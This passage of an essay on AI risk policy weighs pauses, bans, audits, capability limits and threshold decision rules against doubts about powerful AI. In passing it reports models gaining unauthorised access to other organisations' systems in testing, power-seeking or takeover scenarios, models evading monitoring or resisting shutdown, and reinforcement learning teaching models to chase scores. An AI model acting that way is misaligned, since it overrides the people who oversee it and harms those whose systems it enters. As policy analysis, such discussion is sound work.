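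Researchers can at least look for the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people use language models, and separates harmless deference from disempowerment. Someone who follows an AI's advice hasn't necessarily lost anything, but they are worse off if the advice distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. The paper also suggests that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still nominally doing it. That drift would be evidence that the process had started, but not that it would continue until people had no influence left.

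### How capable the AI would have to be

None of these arguments needs superintelligence, but they differ in how much of the powerful-AI assumption they keep.

| Argument | Capability | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt gradually | Useful in many industries, with possible harmful uses | Faster improvement than the old technology | Damage that exceeds an industry's output and may be irreversible |
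| Kulveit and co-authors: gradual disempowerment | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most work | Faster than institutions can adapt | Control of the economy, culture and state passes from people for good |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk | Strong at some tasks, such as hacking, persuasion and routine office work | Harms arrive faster than people can repair them | Enough combined damage to cause an irreversible collapse |

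Acemoglu and Lensman's argument requires the least capability from AI. It could apply to AI that never matched human experts, as long as the AI was useful and its harms were hard to undo. It also supports the mildest conclusion, which is to adopt AI more slowly where it could do the most damage.

Kulveit's gradual disempowerment scenario requires much more capable AI. An AI that can replace people in most work is close to AGI, and replacing them in physical jobs would also take capable robots. Partial automation may not be enough. If AI did 90% of all work but the economy couldn't run without the other 10%, the people who did that 10% could still strike, and governments would still need to keep them healthy and willing to work. Carlsmith's argument requires AI that excels at only a few powerful tasks, but that AI must also seek power. Someone who expects AGI but trusts developers to make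 it obedient should therefore worry more about gradual disempowerment than about Carlsmith's scenario.

Kasirzadeh assumes less capable AI than Kulveit does, because the systems she describes don't have to be good at everything, or even at the same things. Much of what she describes, such as AI-made propaganda and AI-assisted hacking, already exists on a smaller scale. Her stronger assumption is that society is fragile enough for these systems together to ruin it permanently. Better AI would make that more likely, but so would neglected power grids and distrusted governments.

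## Which policies depend on the assumption

Repairing a power grid is worthwhile even if AI never improves again, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence makes sense only if someone could build it. Most AI policies fall between these two in how much they depend on the powerful-AI assumption. The table shows which parts of that assumption each of the eight cases uses and what its supporters must add to reach their advice.

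| Case | Parts of the assumption | Other key premise | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth equations (Eth, Davidson and Houlden) | Speed, and superhuman ability at AI research | Better software speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down | Safeguards before companies automate their research |
| Fault tree (Barrett and Baum) | Capability and power | Containment and attempts at safe goals both fail | Compare review boards, safety research and confinement by how much each lowers the risk |
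| Six premises (Carlsmith) | Power, from AI that excels at a few important tasks | Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | None stated, but the argument supports alignment research, testing and monitoring |
| Race models (Armstrong, Hendrycks and their colleagues) | Power | Coming second is worth little | Build trust and merge projects, or deter rivals by sabotage |
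| Simulated timelines (AI Futures Project) | All three, especially speed | Companies are not on track to align superhuman AI | A pause, then an international agreement |
| Timing (Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares) | Capability and power | Research soon makes a launch much safer (Bostrom) or almost certainly doesn't (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A short pause after AGI, or a ban |
| AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Rising capability only | People can control AI without relying on alignment | Resilience instead of restriction |
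| Caution without superintelligence (Acemoglu, Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and others) | Power, in the form of lasting damage | Harm builds up faster than people can repair it | Mainly slower adoption where AI could do the most damage |

Nearly every case relies on an assumption about AI's power, but only the growth equations and the timelines depend heavily on speed. The other premises matter just as much, since Bostrom shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of AI's power but gives very different advice.

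*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by features other than how capable the AI is, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one system or many cause it. Even if AI never becomes superintelligent, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse, for example, and investigating past failures helps against accidents.

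### Taking the assumption apart

We can test which parts of the assumption a policy needs by removing one part and keeping the other two. Without capability, AI stays near human level, although millions of cheap copies could still have large effects. Without speed, superintelligence takes decades to arrive. Without power, AI quickly becomes superintelligent, but people or practical obstacles keep it from affecting much. The entries below are judgements, not results from a model.

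| Policy | Without capability | Without speed | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ban on superintelligence | Pointless | Can wait | Not worth the cost |
| Pause before deployment | Useful | Less urgent | Shrinks to ordinary product testing |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Weak | Weak | Pointless |
| Licensing | Useful for specific dangerous abilities | Can follow evidence of harm | Hard to justify |
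| Outside audits | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Transparency | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Alignment research | Useful | Useful | Useful, but less important |
| Resilience | Useful | Useful | Useful |

Slow progress only partly weakens the case for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the first AI strong enough to kill everyone, and that AI would be just as deadly if it took 30 years to build. But slower progress would give governments more time to study weaker systems and negotiate a treaty.

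How much a pause has to cover depends on how fast AI can improve itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes holding back finished models from slowing development itself. Delaying a release gives testers and defenders time however fast AI is forecast to improve, but the company can meanwhile use the model to build a better one. If self-improvement is fast, a pause has to cover that internal work too.

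Anthropic is trying a small version of this. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule has more effect the faster AI improves. If a company finished a model every four months and could do nothing else while it waited, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. If it finished one every 11 days, the cycle would more than double. The 14-day rule would therefore slow development only a little if self-improvement turned out to be slow, but a 60-day wait would lengthen the four-month cycle by about half. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is waiting, and that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work.

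A common objection to pauses is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American advances so closely. If American developers held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

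Deterrence by sabotage depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a great military advantage and that the leader could use it before rivals caught up. If either were false, rivals would have little reason to attack a data centre. But the threat is dangerous even if the assumptions are false, because great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, as Mazarr notes.

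A government doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to require a licence for models that can break into well-defended networks. Requiring one for every new model is harder to justify unless progress is so fast that waiting for evidence of harm would be reckless.

Outside audits, transparency, alignment research and resilience are useful under every assumption about AI's power. Even if AI has little power, someone has to check that its owners aren't giving it more. Customers want AI that does what they ask, however clever it is, and hospitals need protection from ordinary criminals and storms.

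However, a policy that makes sense without the assumption may be inadequate if the assumption is true. Frelinger and Mueller want a strategy that works whatever course AI takes, but theirs works only if society's defences can keep up. Backup generators wouldn't be much use against an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals, such as releasing open models, could backfire.

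### What two rival teams endorsed

In November 2025 the AI 2027 team and the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop at which some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed to find any. They agreed on these policies:

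- Researchers should keep working on alignment, which remains unsolved, and develop controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- People should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better protection.
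- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow AI's progress, test models and coordinate defences.
- AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and information about new capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

The list broadly matches the policies that survived in every column of the table, and it doesn't include bans, pauses, licences or sabotage. This match is good evidence that people don't have to settle the argument about superintelligence before they act. It is weaker evidence about the details of those policies, because two teams can both endorse auditing when one means a one-day inspection and the other means a permanent team of auditors inside the company.

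The two sides no longer agree once AI far exceeds human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect controls other than alignment to help manage AI's effects. The AI 2027 team expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

Much of the case for a pause depends on whether controls other than alignment will keep working. If they will, companies can continue while alignment remains unsolved. If they will eventually fail, companies have to solve alignment or stop before that happens. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi disagrees on a similar question with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for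 the superintelligence it is racing to build.

### How their forecasts have fared

Some of the teams' joint forecasts already look wrong. The teams expected AI to still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he and his colleagues found it surreal to watch a model resolve question after question they had long thought about.

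In mathematics, the forecast failed more than two years early. A defender could reply that people posed the problems, and that checking a proof, unlike checking a new drug, requires no experiment. This defence is reasonable and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that feedback from the real world limits progress. But it still allows for rapid change in any science that relies mostly on reasoning and computers. Pachocki thinks machine learning research could see a similar surge of discoveries as soon as 2027, although it depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

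The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both teams expected that, until strong AGI arrives, automation would speed up AI research but not dramatically, and AI would be unable to work alone for long periods. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before is some evidence against the first expectation, though people may disagree about whether 1.9 times is dramatic. The 15-hour hacking runs in AISI's tests are some evidence against the second.

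Both teams also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed only narrowly, with individual medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a narrower milestone than strong AGI, but a year ago the date would have seemed very early to them. It is too soon to check one of the more modest forecasts, that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

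These misses do little to weaken the case for the policies, since the teams chose measures they considered sensible on any timeline. But the misses make the disagreement about control more urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND look for agreement on goals instead of forecasts. Fudan University's summary of the paper, published under the same title (2026), describes a debate polarised between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. The RAND researchers argue that humanity can enjoy AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI and competing powers maintain enough stability to make that possible.

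Both goals matter even without superintelligence, because gradual disempowerment could threaten the first and an unjustified fear of a rival's lead could threaten the second. On this diagnosis, deterrence also has a drawback, since an attack that stopped a dangerous project could destroy the stability that everyone needs. People who share both goals can still disagree about licences or pauses, because they disagree about how much AI threatens each goal.

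### When the assumption turns against caution

If AI is certain to fail and becomes steadily more dangerous, safety work could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, illustrate this with a climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

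1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't do the safety work. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll rises tenfold every year. Without safety work, AI fails next year and kills 100,000. If safety work delays the failure by three years, the failure kills 100 million. Even if the work had a 90% chance of preventing the failure permanently, the expected toll would still be 10 million.

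The result depends on how fast the harm grows. If the death toll only doubled each year, failure would kill 20,000 people next year or 160,000 three years later. Safety work with a 90% chance of permanently preventing failure would then be worthwhile, because it would lower the expected toll from 20,000 to 16,000. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

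Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people. Safety also gets harder to improve the closer it gets to perfect, while causing damage doesn't require precision. AI could help with the safeguards, but if it were equally capable of protecting and harming, a brief period in which harm outpaced protection could be disastrous.

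Other policies would limit the damage, as a net would protect the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think that limiting damage faces the same obstacles, and that nobody can undo deaths. They concede that a measure can both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, might be worth having even if they let the climber get higher.

Another objection is that the argument considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if nothing can save the town and the city. They reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in this way, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

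This objection seems stronger than they allow. After a fall, the climber starts again from the ground, but AI developers can resume with everything they had before the accident. In the tenfold example, suppose the early failure kills 100,000 people and development continues. Three years later AI is as powerful as it would have been without the failure, and a second failure can still kill 100 million. Refusing to do the safety work helps only if the early failure makes people stop, slow down or build much better defences, and Carlsmith gave good reasons not to count on that.

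Cappelen and colleagues say the argument's policy consequences could include bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware, so it doesn't support racing ahead, either. Someone who accepts the premises should distrust safety work that makes companies comfortable building stronger AI, but welcome limits on how powerful AI becomes.

### Limits and audits in late 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they can still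 monitor their models.

Altman and Brockman want limits even for perfectly aligned AI, since it could still escape human control. Their proposal therefore doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premise that AI seeks power against its owners' wishes, but it does depend on assumptions about AI's capability and power. If AI never far surpasses people, well-placed limits would sacrifice almost nothing, which makes them easier to defend than an immediate ban. Shared limits would also help with a problem from the race models. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

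It is hard to decide what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text kept out of its training. Developers often report its logarithm, which falls as predictions improve. Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that models typically gave the correct next piece rose only from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

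Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit within a narrow range of scores without knowing which abilities lie on either side of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief doubts that scores from different companies are directly comparable.

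Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

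| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Kaplan adds that companies could game a perplexity limit or respond to it by doing more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores if the training tasks are flawed. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI less safe.

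Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses later training and wanted to combine it with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they may appear. Kaplan mainly wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. According to IT之家, he would combine general capability tests with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up research, put outside auditors inside companies, and wait before using each new model to build its successor. Most of these measures target speed and control, while OpenAI's proposal mainly targets capability.

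The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, depends on none of the three parts. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without permission. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, so the companies had enough reason for audits even without a forecast of superintelligence.

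Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise with a very shallow audit.

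METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the terms matter. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and used it heavily. But METR had secured the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. If the accord's signatories gave every auditor at least those rights, readers would know which reassuring results they had to take on trust.

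## Choosing a policy while the assumption is in doubt

A government can require outside audits without deciding whether AI will become very powerful. Before it adopts strict licensing, a long pause or a ban, it has to decide how likely that outcome must be for the policy to be worth its drawbacks.

Suppose a policy gains B if the assumption is true and costs H if it is false, and let p be the probability that it is true. The expected gain is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × H, so the policy is worthwhile when

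p > H / (B + H).

With B = 20 and H = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A minister who thought the assumption had a 10% chance of being true should still adopt this policy, since the expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 0.9.

### What goes into B and H

B, the expected harm the policy prevents, is much smaller than the harm of a catastrophe, because powerful AI might not cause one and the policy might not prevent it. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing it, and the policy removes a fifth of that risk. Then B = 1,000 × 10% × 1/5 = 20.

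Any benefit that the policy delays or prevents must be subtracted from B. If the lost benefits of powerful AI come to 15 units, B falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 17%. If they exceed 20 units, no probability is high enough to justify the policy. This is how Bostrom can expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful and still favor only a short pause.

The argument that even a small chance is enough depends on a very large B. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues, for example, that even if money spent on preparing for AI has a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% justifies the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success must be worth about 20,000 times the cost, which puts the threshold at 0.005%.

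Winter and Bullock use this argument only for measures that have few downsides apart from their cost. They oppose a ban on AI research because it could make H very large too. They cite nuclear power, where they think overregulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect drastic restrictions to make society more fragile.

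A small side effect can change the answer. Suppose ordinary AI would have helped to stop pandemics, so a ban raises the chance of another catastrophe of the same size by half a percentage point. That adds 5 units to H and raises the threshold from 5% to 23%, but nobody can estimate such effects to within half a point.

Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so there could be infinities on both sides, and the calculation would then have no answer. This seems a decisive objection to using infinity instead of comparing the risks, though one risk could still be much larger than the other.

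### How long the future has to be

Bostrom's timing model leaves out everyone who might yet be born, and including them makes B far larger. Many people who work on existential risk therefore believe that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this is unlikely unless humanity soon becomes very much safer.

He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the expected value of the whole future equals the value of four centuries. The general formula is (1 − r)/r, which gives 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

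Now suppose someone halves the risk for this century only. If the risk was 20% per century, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.5, and if it was 2%, from 49 to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, because when the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but the future it protects is shorter. Removing all of this century's risk would add just one century.

Pessimism looks like an even weaker reason to act when equal cuts in percentage points are compared. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

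Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times the value of this century when r, the risk per century, is 0.2%, and 4.5 times when r is 20%.

A pessimist can best get an astronomical value for reducing risk by supposing that the danger is temporary, an idea the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during that time and much lower afterwards.

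| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) The value is high only if the perils end soon and the later risk is very low.

He finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Nobody has explained how growing wiser would help humanity cut the risk a thousandfold. The hope that richer societies will spend more on safety rests on an economic model which assumes that risk comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists attribute it to new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would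 probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

That leaves superintelligence as a main reason to expect permanent safety. If its goals were good, it might block every other danger, including hostile AI, for as long as civilisation lasted. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too big for his paper. Anyone who relies on the argument uses the powerful-AI assumption twice, because AI must be dangerous enough to threaten extinction and also capable enough to make extinction almost impossible.

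Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *Charting the precipice* lists 18 premises that this argument may need, including that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks and that the lives of future animals wouldn't be too bad. The report says it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, perhaps below 1%. But it also says that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and long lists of premises tend to produce low probabilities, as with Carlsmith's six.

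### Replies to Thorstad

Even a small chance of permanent safety may still make it very valuable to reduce risk now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if there is no chance of safety. With a 1% chance, it is worth 1.7 centuries, which is not astronomical but is still a good reply to anyone who dismisses the time of perils entirely.

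Critics can also object to the assumption that the later risk stays constant. If the risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never going extinct, and its expected future would be infinite. But anyone who assumes this would have to explain why the risk should keep halving. Thorstad points out that pessimists think the risk is high now because of new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful.

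Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that calculations of this kind often confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one period, and ignore other dangers and population changes. He argues that once these mistakes are corrected, preventing extinction looks much less valuable than leading estimates suggest.

Cheap precautions still deserve consideration, and Thorstad accepts that some could be worthwhile for people alive today. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of those people on average. If it worked only when the powerful-AI assumption was true, and that had a 5% chance, it would still save 400,000 on average. Valuing each life at $1 million would justify spending up to $400 billion. The possibility of an astronomically large future therefore matters mainly when judging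 policies that also have enormous costs.

Relying on it also means acting on small probabilities of vast gains, which Rethink Priorities notes can become fanatical. That criticism is fair when a policy's threshold is one in a million, but much weaker when the threshold is 5%, since people routinely insure themselves against less likely disasters.

### Waiting for a trigger

The threshold rule treats the choice as final, but a government or company can also commit now to a policy that starts only if AI reaches a measured level of capability. Anthropic's plan to strengthen its security as AI speeds up its research is an example of such an "if-then commitment".

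A reliable trigger avoids the loss H when the assumption is false, but it may come too late when the assumption is true. With B = 20 and H = 1, as before, and p = 10%, acting now gains 1.1 on average. Waiting gains an average of 2 if the trigger always comes in time, and 1 if it has a 50% chance of doing so. Waiting is therefore better if the trigger has more than a 55% chance of coming in time.

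| Probability that the assumption is true | Average gain from acting now | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely trigger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 55% |
| 25% | 4.25 | 85% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 95% |

Waiting is usually the better choice for someone who doubts the assumption, even with a mediocre trigger, but someone who thinks the assumption is as likely to be true as false would need a nearly perfect trigger to justify waiting. False alarms would make waiting somewhat less attractive in every row.

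A good trigger is hard to find. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency update such definitions, within limits set by elected politicians.

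### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their case rests on four premises: AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, nobody knows what it will be like, some government oversight will eventually be necessary, and preparing for it takes years.

The preparation would mostly involve gathering information and hiring people. Developers would send sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest. Agencies would test models, help companies protect them from theft, and perhaps keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

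"Radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures because the stakes are so high and the measures burden innovation so little. In the threshold rule's terms, they want policies with a very low H. If AI progress stalls, taxpayers will have wasted some money, but nobody will have given up a useful technology.

They also argue that supporters of a ban should back these measures, since a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That seems right, provided the preparation doesn't become an excuse to put off everything else. A treaty would need inspectors and technical staff too.

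A common worry is that officials with new abilities will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected bodies can supervise the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials little power to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its opponents. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example, saying officials appeared to abuse powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime.

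### When the trigger comes too late

A fast takeoff is the main difficulty for any policy that waits. Suppose a government needs six months to confirm a measurement and act on it. If software doubles every three months, the trigger must be two doublings below the dangerous level, or a quarter of it. If software doubles every 11 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, the trigger must be more than 16 doublings below, or about a hundred-thousandth of the dangerous level. Today's systems might already be past that point, in which case the commitment would be a restriction that applies now.

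Responding faster works better than lowering the trigger. If a company had to stop automatically on reaching the trigger and prove that it was safe to continue, the response could take days instead of months. But the government would need legal authority in advance and some way to see what was happening inside the company.

This exposes a gap in *Radical Optionality*. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligence, call for quick and decisive executive action. Without emergency powers, a well-informed government might recognise the danger and be unable to stop it. Their fear that such powers would be abused is reasonable, so a narrow power to halt a particular training run for a short time, with prompt court review, might be better than either broad emergency powers or none.

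Winter and Bullock say preparation takes years, and warn that governments will probably miss the chance to respond proportionately if they wait until the risks are unmistakable. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, much of the work won't be finished in time. It would still be worth starting, because the forecast may be wrong and even partial preparation would help.

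### Can evidence settle the dispute?

Waiting is most useful if evidence will eventually lead people to agree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) examines the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it.

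For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people are prosperous but powerless, which Carlsmith would count as a catastrophe.

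The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

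The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR would find that AI could operate on its own in the wild and resist being switched off. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

That figure is an average over the possible answers, and a surprising answer could move an individual's estimate much further. At least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, such a question might have a 20% chance of an alarming answer that raises the estimate to 3.4%, while the other answer lowers it to 0.4%. For a concerned person who starts at 25%, it might have a 20% chance of a reassuring answer that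 lowers the estimate to 6.2%, while the other answer raises it to about 30%. Even if the sceptic got the alarming answer and the concerned person got the reassuring one, the concerned person's estimate would still be nearly twice the sceptic's.

Much of the disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were cleverer, arrived. The two groups' median forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, however. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

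Forecasters' track records haven't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 forecasts from a separate tournament in 2022. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions, people with accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risk than people with inaccurate ones.

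A government may therefore have to choose a policy while experts still disagree, but for many policies the disagreement won't change the decision. The threshold rule also applies when p is the chance of catastrophe, B is the policy's benefit if a catastrophe would otherwise happen, and H is its harm if one wouldn't. At the concerned group's 20%, the policy is worthwhile if B is more than four times H. At the sceptics' 0.12%, B has to be more than about 830 times H. Both groups should support a reporting rule that takes a few emails and has a modest chance of preventing a disaster, and both should reject a policy for which B is only twice H. They have reason to disagree only about policies for which B is between 4 and about 830 times H, which probably include most serious proposals for a pause.
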